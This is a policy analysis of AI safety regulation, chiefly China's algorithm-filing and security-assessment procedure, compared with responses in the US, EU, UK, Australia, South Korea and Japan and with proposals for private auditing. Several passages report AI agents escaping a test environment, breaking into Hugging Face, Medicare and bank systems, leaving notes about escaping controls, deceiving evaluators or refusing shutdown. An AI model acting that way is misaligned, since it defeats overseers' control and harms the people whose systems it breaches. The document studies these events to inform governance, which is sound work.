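The procedure began with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps and search results. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, a provider had to file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Article 24 gave the provider ten working days after launch to file online, so officials learned about algorithms that were already in use. The filing included a self-assessment and details such as the algorithm's type and field of use.

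In January 2023 the CAC extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Rules on generative AI followed that August. Like the earlier rules, their Article 17 applies to services that can sway or mobilise the public. It requires providers to file under the 2022 system and undergo a security assessment, which they must now pass before release.

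This layering means companies now have to file twice, once with the central CAC for the algorithm and once with the provincial cyberspace office for the generative service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). The main steps for a new chatbot are as follows.

1. The provider assembles documents showing that it trained the model on lawful data, followed the rules for labelling that data and has a plan for monitoring the service.
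2. It tests the model against 31 risks listed in a TC260 standard of April 2025, which sets numerical pass marks.
3. It files the algorithm centrally and submits the service to the provincial office.
4. The central CAC completes the national filing. Once the service is running, the provider must display the model's name and filing number.

An app that merely calls a model already on the list only has to register with the local office.

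The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October 2026. Neither figure is a count of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. The national list had 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the CAC added about 50 a month over the next ten months. At that pace, officials probably rely heavily on standard documents and the companies' own tests. The CAC's notice does not give the number of failed applications, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the assessment is.

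Officials call the procedure filing, but it works much like licensing. Asia Society describes it as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI. Guha and colleagues thought licensing would be hard for the United States because it would need a dedicated agency and testing standards. China already had a filing system, provincial offices to take applications and a committee that could write the tests when ChatGPT appeared, and its rules took effect less than nine months later.

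The CAC also enforces its rules on a large scale. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The campaign is part of *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"), a series of internet clean-ups. The CAC can evidently reach many companies quickly, but these figures mostly measure control of content.

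### Content tests and frontier risks

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service. None of the groups includes a test of how much a model could help an attacker or whether it might escape human control. The 2023 rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

A content test can still catch some dangerous behaviour, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. But it checks only the model's answers, and a capability test is needed to measure what someone could achieve with the model's help. A model could pass a content test by refusing to answer and still be dangerous once a user got around its safeguards.

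| Frontier risk | What a content test could catch | What a test of the capability would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | An answer containing malicious code | How often a non-expert obtains a complete, working attack, one of CAICT's concerns |
| Biological misuse | An answer describing a banned agent | Knowledge and laboratory skills that make such an agent easier to produce, which the Shanghai laboratory's framework covers |
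| Loss of control | Very little, since the danger lies in the model's actions | Whether the model can copy itself, which DeepSeek reportedly tested without publishing the results |

A provider has to file because its service could influence the public, so the rules probably also don't cover a very capable model that a company uses only internally. The rules would have done little about a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, when models broke out during a test.

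### Does a content regulator produce content rules?

The CAC's history explains the form of the procedure well, because the filing system, the public-opinion trigger and the clean-up campaigns all existed before the generative AI rules. Zhang and colleagues also cite research by Zou and others, who found an emphasis on content safety throughout China's AI regulations.

In a February 2024 text on basic security requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and named self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The people writing the tests had therefore thought of frontier risks more than a year before the 2025 standard, but did not turn them into required tests. This makes it harder to show that officials overlooked these risks because they were used to policing content. The test writers may have lacked reliable methods, wanted to spare companies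 the cost, or considered the risks remote, but the published documents do not show which.

TC260 has continued to address these risks in non-binding guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 and the 2025 update cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee released a third version on 14 September 2026, prepared under CAC guidance with companies and research bodies, including one of the CAC's technical centres.

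The framework's third version says much more about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, describes provisions that would give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky actions. The framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It lists threats to ideological security alongside these dangers, and classifies supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI. So a committee working under a content regulator can write about frontier risks, but it adds these risks to its older concerns and leaves them out of the binding tests.

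The CAC's newest binding rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, stay closer to its usual work. They apply to human-like services, such as AI companions, based on how a service interacts with people rather than how capable its model is. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents ahead of the rules. By the end of October, one human-like service was among the latest additions to the national list.

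Some evidence also suggests that content rules do not depend on having a content regulator. In November 2026 the National Data Administration, an NDRC body that builds markets for data, published draft guidance for AI companies. Under the draft, the agency would tell companies not to generate material that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values, and to set up emergency procedures, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). The agency has no history of policing speech. It may have copied the CAC's language, but a simpler explanation is that party leaders want every agency to control content. That would also explain why they built such a strong content regulator.

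Other agencies have dealt with risks that have little to do with content. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might delete emails and production data if it misunderstood an instruction. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take the agent over. Each body treated the agent as the kind of problem it already handled, which supports the institutional explanation better than the CAC's record alone does. The term "content-centred" is therefore a more accurate description of the CAC's procedure than of Chinese AI regulation as a whole.

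A national AI law could change which agency leads AI regulation, but China did not have one by early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC promised that month to speed up work on comprehensive legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, had made a similar promise in May, but its list of 14 bills to submit to the legislature did not include an AI law, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). If the NDRC leads the work, the law may be based less on the filing system and more on industrial planning.

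### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society argues that China and the United States both have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the skill to evaluate frontier models. In China, the CAC can clear or block a public service, and the security ministries have powers over cybercrime and state security. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes can assess a model but cannot decide which risks the state should treat as national security matters.

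The Chinese institutes also seem less connected than America's CAISI to the agencies they would need to work with. Asia Society finds no sign that they have comparable relationships with cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, or channels to the police ministry for testing models under classified conditions. They also don't appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does.

Part of the cause is political. Asia Society reports that President Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders so that they check one another, rather than creating a single chain of command. In September 2026, the Foreign Ministry called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), but because of this division it cannot direct the CAC or the industry ministry.

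The gap is much narrower for content. The CAC has the authority, TC260 writes the tests, and thousands of companies have learned what officials expect. Asia Society was mainly concerned with whether China and the United States could hold useful talks on AI safety and did not examine decisions on particular models. Its account explains why China has no strong evaluator of frontier risks, but it does not show whether such an evaluator would have blocked any model the CAC cleared.

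### Frontier risk as an emergency

Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety to two systems China already has: the CAC's filing procedure and the national emergency management system. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials work in four phases: they try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, monitor for early signs, contain the harm and rescue people, and then rebuild. TC260's September 2025 guidelines already apply these phases to generative AI and define ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity.

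The proposal would add two requirements to the filing procedure. A frontier developer would have to submit a safety policy with its other documents, naming several dangerous capabilities beyond its current model's level and the precautions it would take if a model reached each one. It would also have to test for catastrophic risk, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, and report the results. The policy would serve the prevention phase, and the tests would serve the monitoring phase by giving early warning.

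The proposal is a good example of a measure designed around the institutions that will carry it out. Companies already submit documents and test results before release, so officials would not need a new agency to receive more of them. The proposal would also give an institute's tests the force of the CAC's procedure, narrowing the gap that Asia Society describes. It uses language that emergency officials know, so its supporters would not first have to persuade them that AI can cause a disaster.

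However, judging a test result is much harder than receiving one. A provincial office that is good at spotting banned content may not notice that a company ran a biological test badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on good tests, suitable thresholds and companies that keep their word. So far, Chinese companies have a poor record of voluntary disclosure. None of the three that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework had done so, though several foreign signatories had not either. A survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

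A filing before public release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, unless the safety policy covers those stages. Inspectors could check that, but the proposal relies mainly on documents and tests.

The CAC's November notice still describes the filing in terms of the 2023 rules. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) reports that the legislature's leaders considered amendments that month to 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, but does not mention AI in connection with them.

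### Governments that invest, buy and regulate

Chinese governments also fund AI companies, own shares in them and buy their products. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that these roles create tensions that shape the country's AI rules. A strict assessment might protect the public but reduce the value of a state investment.

Cheng and Lim examined company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and found less direct state control of AI firms than many accounts suggest. The state usually holds a minority stake in private AI firms. It can influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, but founders often run the business. Local governments tend to rely more on funding and selective oversight than on commands, and companies help shape the rules. Public bodies that buy from AI firms restrict how those firms may use government data, which limits the advantage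 a contract gives a favoured company. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not show every channel of influence, and they did not measure how state influence affects safety decisions.

Local governments have the clearest conflict of interest. Beijing's cyberspace office handles applications from local developers, while the city advertises its success in getting them through. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), published in January, counted more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. The next month, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) quoted officials as saying that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months. Shanghai subsidizes computing power, training data and the use of AI models.

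Filing may have become faster in Beijing because officials and companies learned how to prepare a good application, so the speed alone does not prove that officials have become lenient. The central CAC completes every national filing, which limits how much a city can favour a local company. Local offices handle the 955 registered apps alone, so those apps are more exposed to local pressure. Evidence of favouritism would be stronger if state-backed companies passed with weaker test results than their competitors, but the CAC's notices list only completed filings, without scores or refusals.

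## How much do institutions explain?

Beijing's approvals may be quick because its officials are experienced or because the city government wants its AI companies to succeed. Much of the evidence from Brussels, Washington and London also has a second possible explanation. To find out how much institutional structure explains, researchers need cases where institutional and alternative explanations predict different results.

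### The rival explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is company interests, whether through lobbying or regulatory capture. If these decide policy, as in Domhoff's account of American social policy, a measure that companies oppose should fail even if the regulator could easily run it, and one that they accept should pass even where no regulator exists. The institutional account gives no reason to expect either. New York's loss of its audit requirement may fit the first prediction, and Australia's plans may fit the second. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, and the government backed it a month later.

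The location of AI firms could affect policy in two opposite ways. A government without developers of its own may regulate strictly because foreigners bear the cost, or hold back because foreign firms could leave its market. Either way, location should lead to different policies even under the same regulator. The EU provides a rough test, because the Commission was going to enforce the rules on general-purpose models for every member state. France and Germany, which opposed binding rules in November 2023, had promising developers in Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. But Italy also opposed them, without a comparable company to protect. Location also affects access to models. Washington interrupted the British testing institute's access to American models, which nothing about the institute would have predicted.

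The policies regulators adopt may reflect officials' prevailing beliefs about AI and the purpose of the state. If so, agencies in one country should write similar rules even when their tools differ, and an agency should use the same tools differently when its leaders' beliefs change. The best example so far is China's National Data Administration, which drafted content rules despite having no history of policing speech.

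Party control predicts that policy will change after elections and that governments of the same party will adopt similar policies. The second prediction is less reliable. For example, California's Democratic governor vetoed a frontier AI bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

If international rivalry shapes AI safety policy, governments would relax safety rules when they fear falling behind, and prefer controls that also keep the technology from a competitor. Rivals would respond similarly whatever their domestic institutions. But governments can also cite rivalry as a reason for tighter control, so the explanation is useful only if it specifies in advance whether a government will relax or tighten its rules.

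### Responses to the 2026 incidents

One way to compare these explanations is to look at how different regulators responded to the same event, in this case the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had loosened some of its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could hack. According to tportal's *Šef hakiranog startupa poručio OpenAI-ju*, which draws partly on Reuters' reporting, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model began trying to leave its test environment around 9 July. It escaped through the software that fetched program packages and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, using stolen credentials and further flaws.

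Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI announced its part five days later. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

Governments were not all responding to quite the same event, because other incidents soon came to light. Australia acted mainly because a different OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, its public health insurance system, in June. By the autumn, American, European and British officials were also responding to breaches by Anthropic's models.

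| Authority | What it did next | Power it used |
|---|---|---|
| US state attorneys general | Fifteen told OpenAI by 4 August to preserve its records | Their general powers to investigate and sue |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demanded documents on 14 October and testimony on 26 October | Consumer-protection law |
| EU AI Office | Requested information in August and again in November | The AI Act |
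| UK government | Reported to Parliament on 7 September and promised changes to a cyber bill on 12 October | None over developers |
| Australian government | Ordered a review in September and accepted its 18 recommendations on 10 November | None specific to AI developers; a bill is due in 2027 |

The American authorities used laws written for other purposes. The attorneys general sought records that included notes OpenAI's agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. The FTC sent each company more than 50 pages of demands, covering marketing and privacy as well as safety incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and Arizona's confirmed a criminal inquiry into reports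 that AI agents had entered banks' systems, according to a single account, Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập* (2026).

European officials had a law written for AI models but had to argue that it applied. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission could face its first legal clashes with the companies if it maintains a broad reading of the AI Act that covers an escaped test model. Britain had no comparable law. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) informed Parliament of the incidents, including some that the AI Security Institute had reported.

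These first steps fit the institutional account, since most authorities used a procedure they already had. But this is weak evidence, because almost any authority begins by asking questions. President Trump's new AI task force also acted beyond its formal powers. It ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, Infobae reports, although the announcement creating it had given it no powers of its own. A company might obey anyway to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

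Britain and Australia are the most useful pair to compare. Both have a parliamentary system, a Labour government and a testing institute without compulsory powers. Neither has a frontier AI statute, and both depend on American models. Yet Australia plans a regulator that could evaluate models and impose large penalties, while Britain has promised only changes to a cyber bill. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the October plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on AI developers.

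Institutions, party and location all look too similar to explain that difference. A simpler explanation is that an AI agent had entered an Australian government system, whereas the British minister was still warning that a comparable attack was likely. In December 2025, Australia had shelved an earlier proposal for mandatory AI guardrails and decided to rely on existing laws. Its institutions changed little in the eleven months before it reversed course. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) shows that ministers were already discussing new laws on 25 September, within weeks of learning about the breach.

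However, an attack on a government's own systems does not always lead to a new regulator. Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the US State Department's website, according to Infobae, but the administration still preferred voluntary agreements. The companies' location and the administration's views explain more here, since the companies are American and the White House had spent eighteen months arguing against regulation.

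The gap between Britain and Australia may also shrink. Several news reports treat Australia's reporting duty as settled, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review's third recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* says that companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, and that ministers will examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. British ministers also promised binding rules in 2024 and have not introduced them. The bill due in 2027 will also be a better test of the company-interest explanation, because developers have welcomed incident reporting but may resist a regulator with large penalties.

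### The same agencies under two presidents

In January 2025 the American presidency changed hands while the federal agencies and their statutes stayed nearly the same. In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. President Trump immediately revoked Biden's requirement that companies report safety tests. In May 2025 his export bureau said it would rescind the rule on weights, just before companies had to comply with it.

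The agencies' powers cannot explain these reversals, because the bureau worked under the same export law before and after. Party control and prevailing ideas predict them easily. Trump's first AI order prioritized American leadership in AI over the reporting duties his predecessor had created.

Inherited procedures explain regulators' choice of tools better than their aims. Both administrations tested models by agreement through the same institute and used the export bureau when they wanted to control a model. In July 2023, under a Democratic chair, the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for records about ChatGPT, and three years later a Republican chair sent a longer one.

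Party control does not explain every decision either. The administration that gave up licences for model weights in 2025 required licences for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Neither the party nor the law had changed in between, so alarm about the models' hacking abilities and hostility towards Anthropic better explain the change.

This comparison covers one country and one change of president. Trump also changed the agencies somewhat by removing the FTC's Democratic commissioners, and AI models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023. Even so, a regulator's powers don't reliably predict whether a new president will want to use them.

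### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both left AI policy with executive bodies that also promote the industry. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT administers the AI Basic Act. Japan's AI Promotion Act created a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers, which the prime minister chairs and the Cabinet Office supports. Each country also has an AI safety institute without power to punish companies. If the type of lead body determined policy, the two laws should be similar.

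| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 22 January 2026 | Fully since 1 September 2025 |
| Duties on companies | Tell users about AI and label its output; manage the risks of high-impact systems and very large models; appoint a local representative if large and foreign | Try to cooperate with government policy |
| Government powers | Demand information, inspect, order corrections | Request information, issue guidance, disclose non-compliance |
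| Maximum fine | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Grace period on fines still running | No fines to impose |

The written laws differ considerably. A frontier developer in South Korea has binding safety duties if its model counts as "high-performance" AI, but the ministry can fine it over those duties only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. It can fine developers directly for simpler failures, such as not telling users about AI or not appointing a representative. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so by December 2026 the difference in enforcement was much smaller than the difference in duties.

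The rival explanations do not account for South Korea's choice especially well. The country has large developers of its own, such as Naver and LG, yet it chose the stricter law. Party control explains little, because the National Assembly passed the law almost unanimously in December 2024, during a presidential impeachment.

A more detailed institutional account better explains the two countries' AI laws. South Korean telecoms and privacy laws already required some foreign companies to appoint local representatives, and ministries already issued corrective orders. Japanese ministries have long relied on informal guidance, which companies often follow to protect their reputation and their relations with officials. But an analyst who has read the new laws could choose the older habits that match them. A fairer test would be to predict another country's AI law from its older statutes before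 its parliament writes it.

### What the cross-national studies measure

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their sources included the AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words along the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. For two terms *x* and *y*, their measure of association is

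NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*,*y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] ÷ [−ln *p*(*x*,*y*)],

where *p*(*x*) is the share of windows containing *x*, and *p*(*x*,*y*) is the share containing both. A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they appear only together.

"Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and with "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). The most influential terms were conformity assessment in the EU network, education and employment in the American one, and generated content in the Chinese one. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things, because older institutional habits lead them to regulate different things in response to a shared fear.

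This fits what the EU's product-safety template and China's filing system would lead one to expect, but the American result is fragile. According to the published counts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them with "safety". A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows of 15 words, so the highest American score seems to come from a single mention. The formula rewards such rare pairs. With roughly 2,000 windows, the total that the scores imply, and "safety" in 280 of them, the calculation is

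ln[0.007 ÷ (0.14 × 0.0075)] ÷ [−ln 0.007] ≈ 0.38.

The European result is firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". But "health and safety" is a stock phrase in EU product law, so the repetition may reflect how officials think about AI or only how lawyers draft. In Chinese, one word covers both national security and technical safety, so some of its broader associations come from the language.

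Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement. The period they study also ends before the US export order of June 2026, which is very different from the sector-by-sector risk management they found in American documents. The main limit on using their study to weigh ideas against institutions is that the two overlap. European officials may treat AI as a product because their law does, or may have chosen that law because they already saw AI as a product. Separating the two would require documents from before each law.

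*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) examines the statistical relationship between state capacity and AI incidents in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. It measures capacity with a United Nations index of online public services, and incidents by whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, recorded any in a country in a given year. The analysis uses 80 observations, compares each country with itself over time, and allows for a general trend.

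The main coefficient was −1.004 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year. The standard error was 0.498, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second model's result was significant at that level, but the model was limited to six countries and 48 observations. Where the database recorded incidents, better online services had no clear relation to the number per person.

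Niu suggests that capable administrations may deal with failures internally before they become public, and concedes that the data cannot show whether a country has fewer failures or only fewer that become public. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the annual observations contain less independent information than their number suggests. An efficient online tax service is also weak evidence that a regulator can test an AI model. Niu did not measure which safety policies governments adopted.

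The study is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that capacity shapes policy, but it does give an adviser a good reason not to treat a low incident count as proof of effective regulation. Australia's government, for example, learned of the June breach only in September, when OpenAI told it.

### Industry as a third regulator

Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the United States and China are partly converging on fragmented AI regulation, whereas we would expect them to regulate very differently if institutions largely determined policy. The United States is moving away from free-market principles towards national security, but constitutional limits leave much of the regulation to states and companies. China keeps central control while letting local governments interpret national policy and experiment.

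Wu attributes the convergence to industry self-governance. Governments in both countries give software developers and platforms considerable autonomy, and some local authorities treat company policies or industry standards as part of the rules on liability. Chip companies operate across borders and can exploit differences between jurisdictions, yet governments also rely on them to enforce export restrictions. Data centres add more local rules. Companies can use competition between local governments to get better terms, and so become a third source of regulation alongside central and local authorities.

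The same industry seems to be pushing two very different states, China and the United States, in the same direction, which counts against a purely institutional account. Beijing's officials give local companies guidance that helps them file faster, which is the kind of local support Wu has in mind. American developers also write their own safety frameworks, which U.S. state laws then require them to publish.

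Countries can converge in who makes the rules and still adopt different rules. A Chinese chatbot provider must pass a security assessment before release, while an American one needs no such approval. Wu's claim of partial convergence allows for this difference, but the difference means that his theory explains companies' role in regulation better than it explains which safety measures a country adopts.

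An institutionalist could also reply that the convergence may come from a shared shortage of experts, without any special power on the industry's part. Regulators in both countries lack experts who can assess frontier models, and the National Recovery Administration's history suggests that regulators in this position hand difficult work to companies. If one government hired enough specialists to run its own tests but still left the testing to companies, that would favor Wu's argument over this one.

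### When policy explains the institutions

A regulator's capacity, which institutional explanations usually treat as a cause of policy, may itself result from the policy legislators want, because they decide how much money and power the regulator gets. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that opponents of an agency use their influence over its design to make it less effective. American politicians who oppose AI licensing could do the same by keeping the federal testing institute small and without legal powers. Their opposition, rather than the institute's weakness, would then explain the absence of licensing.

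A hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose ten legislatures want strict AI rules and ten do not. All ten in the first group adopt licensing and none in the second does, regardless of how strong their regulators are. Eight in the first group also fund a strong regulator, as do two in the second, for other reasons. Licensing then exists in 80% of the countries with strong regulators and 20% of those with weak ones. A strong regulator seems to make licensing four times as likely, although it had no effect. Only a comparison of countries whose legislatures wanted the same thing reveals the mistake.

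Timing helps show whether an institution shaped AI policy or resulted from it. Congress created the FTC in 1914, the EU adopted its product-safety template in 2008, and China's algorithm filing system began months before ChatGPT appeared. None of these was a response to frontier AI, so their influence on later AI measures is fairly good evidence that institutions shape policy. The AI Office, the British and American institutes and New York's new office are weaker evidence, because politicians designed them while deciding what AI policy they wanted. Britain, for example, gave its institute a large budget and no compulsory powers, which looks more like a policy choice than an inherited limit.

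Older bodies still have some of this problem, because legislatures can expand or cut them every year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is much older than the debate about frontier AI, but successive governments chose to keep its budget frozen.

A regulator that was kept weak as a policy choice can still limit what later governments can do. If the new US Congress wanted compulsory testing in 2027, it could pass the law quickly, but a testing institute of a few dozen people could not immediately examine every frontier model. The reason for the weakness also affects how long it lasts. Legislators who neglected an agency may fund it after a serious incident. If they kept it weak on purpose, it will probably stay weak unless they change their minds or lose their majority.

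## What to do when a measure and a regulator do not fit

A government that wants more than its regulator can deliver has five options. It can choose a less demanding measure, expand an existing body, join a testing institute to a body with legal powers, rely on private auditors or regulators, or create a new agency.

| Response | When it suits | Time and money | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
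| Less demanding measure | Officials can handle documents but cannot judge models | Months, and a few staff | Officials learn of dangers from the press, or nobody follows up the reports |
| Expand an existing body | It does similar work and lacks only staff or a few powers | About a year, plus specialists' salaries | Posts stay empty, or older duties absorb the new staff |
| Join an institute to a body with powers | One body has the testers and another has the powers | Months by agreement, longer by statute; little hiring | The enforcer ignores bad test results, or acts without any |
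| Private auditors or regulators | Test methods are fairly settled and there is work for several firms | Two years or more; companies pay much of the cost | Nearly every audit is favourable, and companies drop strict auditors |
| New agency | No existing body is suitable and the work is permanent | Three to four years, and the highest starting cost | It opens late and completes no cases |

The setup times are rough and come from a handful of cases. New York planned to start registering developers about eleven months after its governor gave the work to the state's financial regulator. Bruegel expected an agency for the Digital Services Act to take three to four years. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but auditors do not have to register until January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

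A new agency makes the most sense when every existing agency that could do the job has a conflicting task, such as promoting the AI industry. In January, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure to create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies. The state's September laws instead put its existing Government Operations Agency in charge of supervising auditors.

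A testing body and an enforcer need more than a promise to cooperate. The US Commerce Department houses both CAISI, which tests models, and the export bureau, yet it could restrict Anthropic's models without waiting for CAISI's opinion. A useful agreement would state who can request a test, how soon the testing body must answer, and whether the enforcer must give reasons when it disagrees with the result.

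### How a regulatory market would work

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a five-step scheme in which private firms, supervised by the government, both write the detailed rules for AI developers and check compliance.

1. The government sets an outcome. In an example from Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a model must not make it more likely that a non-state group develops a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
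2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. The government requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The developer can choose between several and switch later.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into tests and technical requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fail to deliver the outcome.

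Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence would hold them all to the same safety standard. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract engineers and investors who would develop better ways to test and monitor AI. They doubt a government department would develop such methods.

The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American securities dealers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, must approve those rules. But the authority has no competitors, so its record is not evidence of whether competition between private regulators would work.

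### The risk that auditors please their clients

A firm that sells regulation to AI developers can win business by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite the credit-rating agencies, whose failure contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded those agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them.

Hadfield replies that a private regulator would lose its entire market if the government revoked its licence, and that its competitors would have a reason to report cheating. Public regulators can also become too close to industry, through campaign money or because officials hope for jobs there. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely under her scheme, and may be less likely. Supervision might also be easier, because a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

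These arguments are weaker for frontier AI because it has so few developers. If five private regulators shared ten developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. The government would also save little effort by overseeing five regulators instead of ten developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that two or three developers could support a competitive market.

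Some outcomes are also hard to check. Officials can count the accidents that self-driving cars cause, but they cannot wait for a biological attack to learn whether a private regulator's tests were adequate. They would have to examine the tests, which takes much of the expertise they were trying to do without. The scheme therefore suits hiring software or self-driving cars better than frontier models. Hadfield accepts that governments would still need technical staff, though perhaps fewer or with different skills. The 2023 paper lists affiliations with OpenAI for Hadfield and Anthropic for Clark.

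CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, of the non-profit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator without its own money may depend on the company it evaluates even for its tools, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

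California's new laws bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. The laws do not require developers to commission audits.

In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that would require independent verification during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on them. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. The verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

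The panel also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. This would remove the developer's easiest way to reward leniency, but also the competition for clients that a regulatory market depends on. For frontier models, assignment looks better, since the market is too small for much competition and a lenient audit could do great harm.

### Public and private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were uncertain and could harm outsiders, where checking was costly, where the information was sensitive and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio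 devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee them.

The study also describes the typical strengths and weaknesses of different evaluators.

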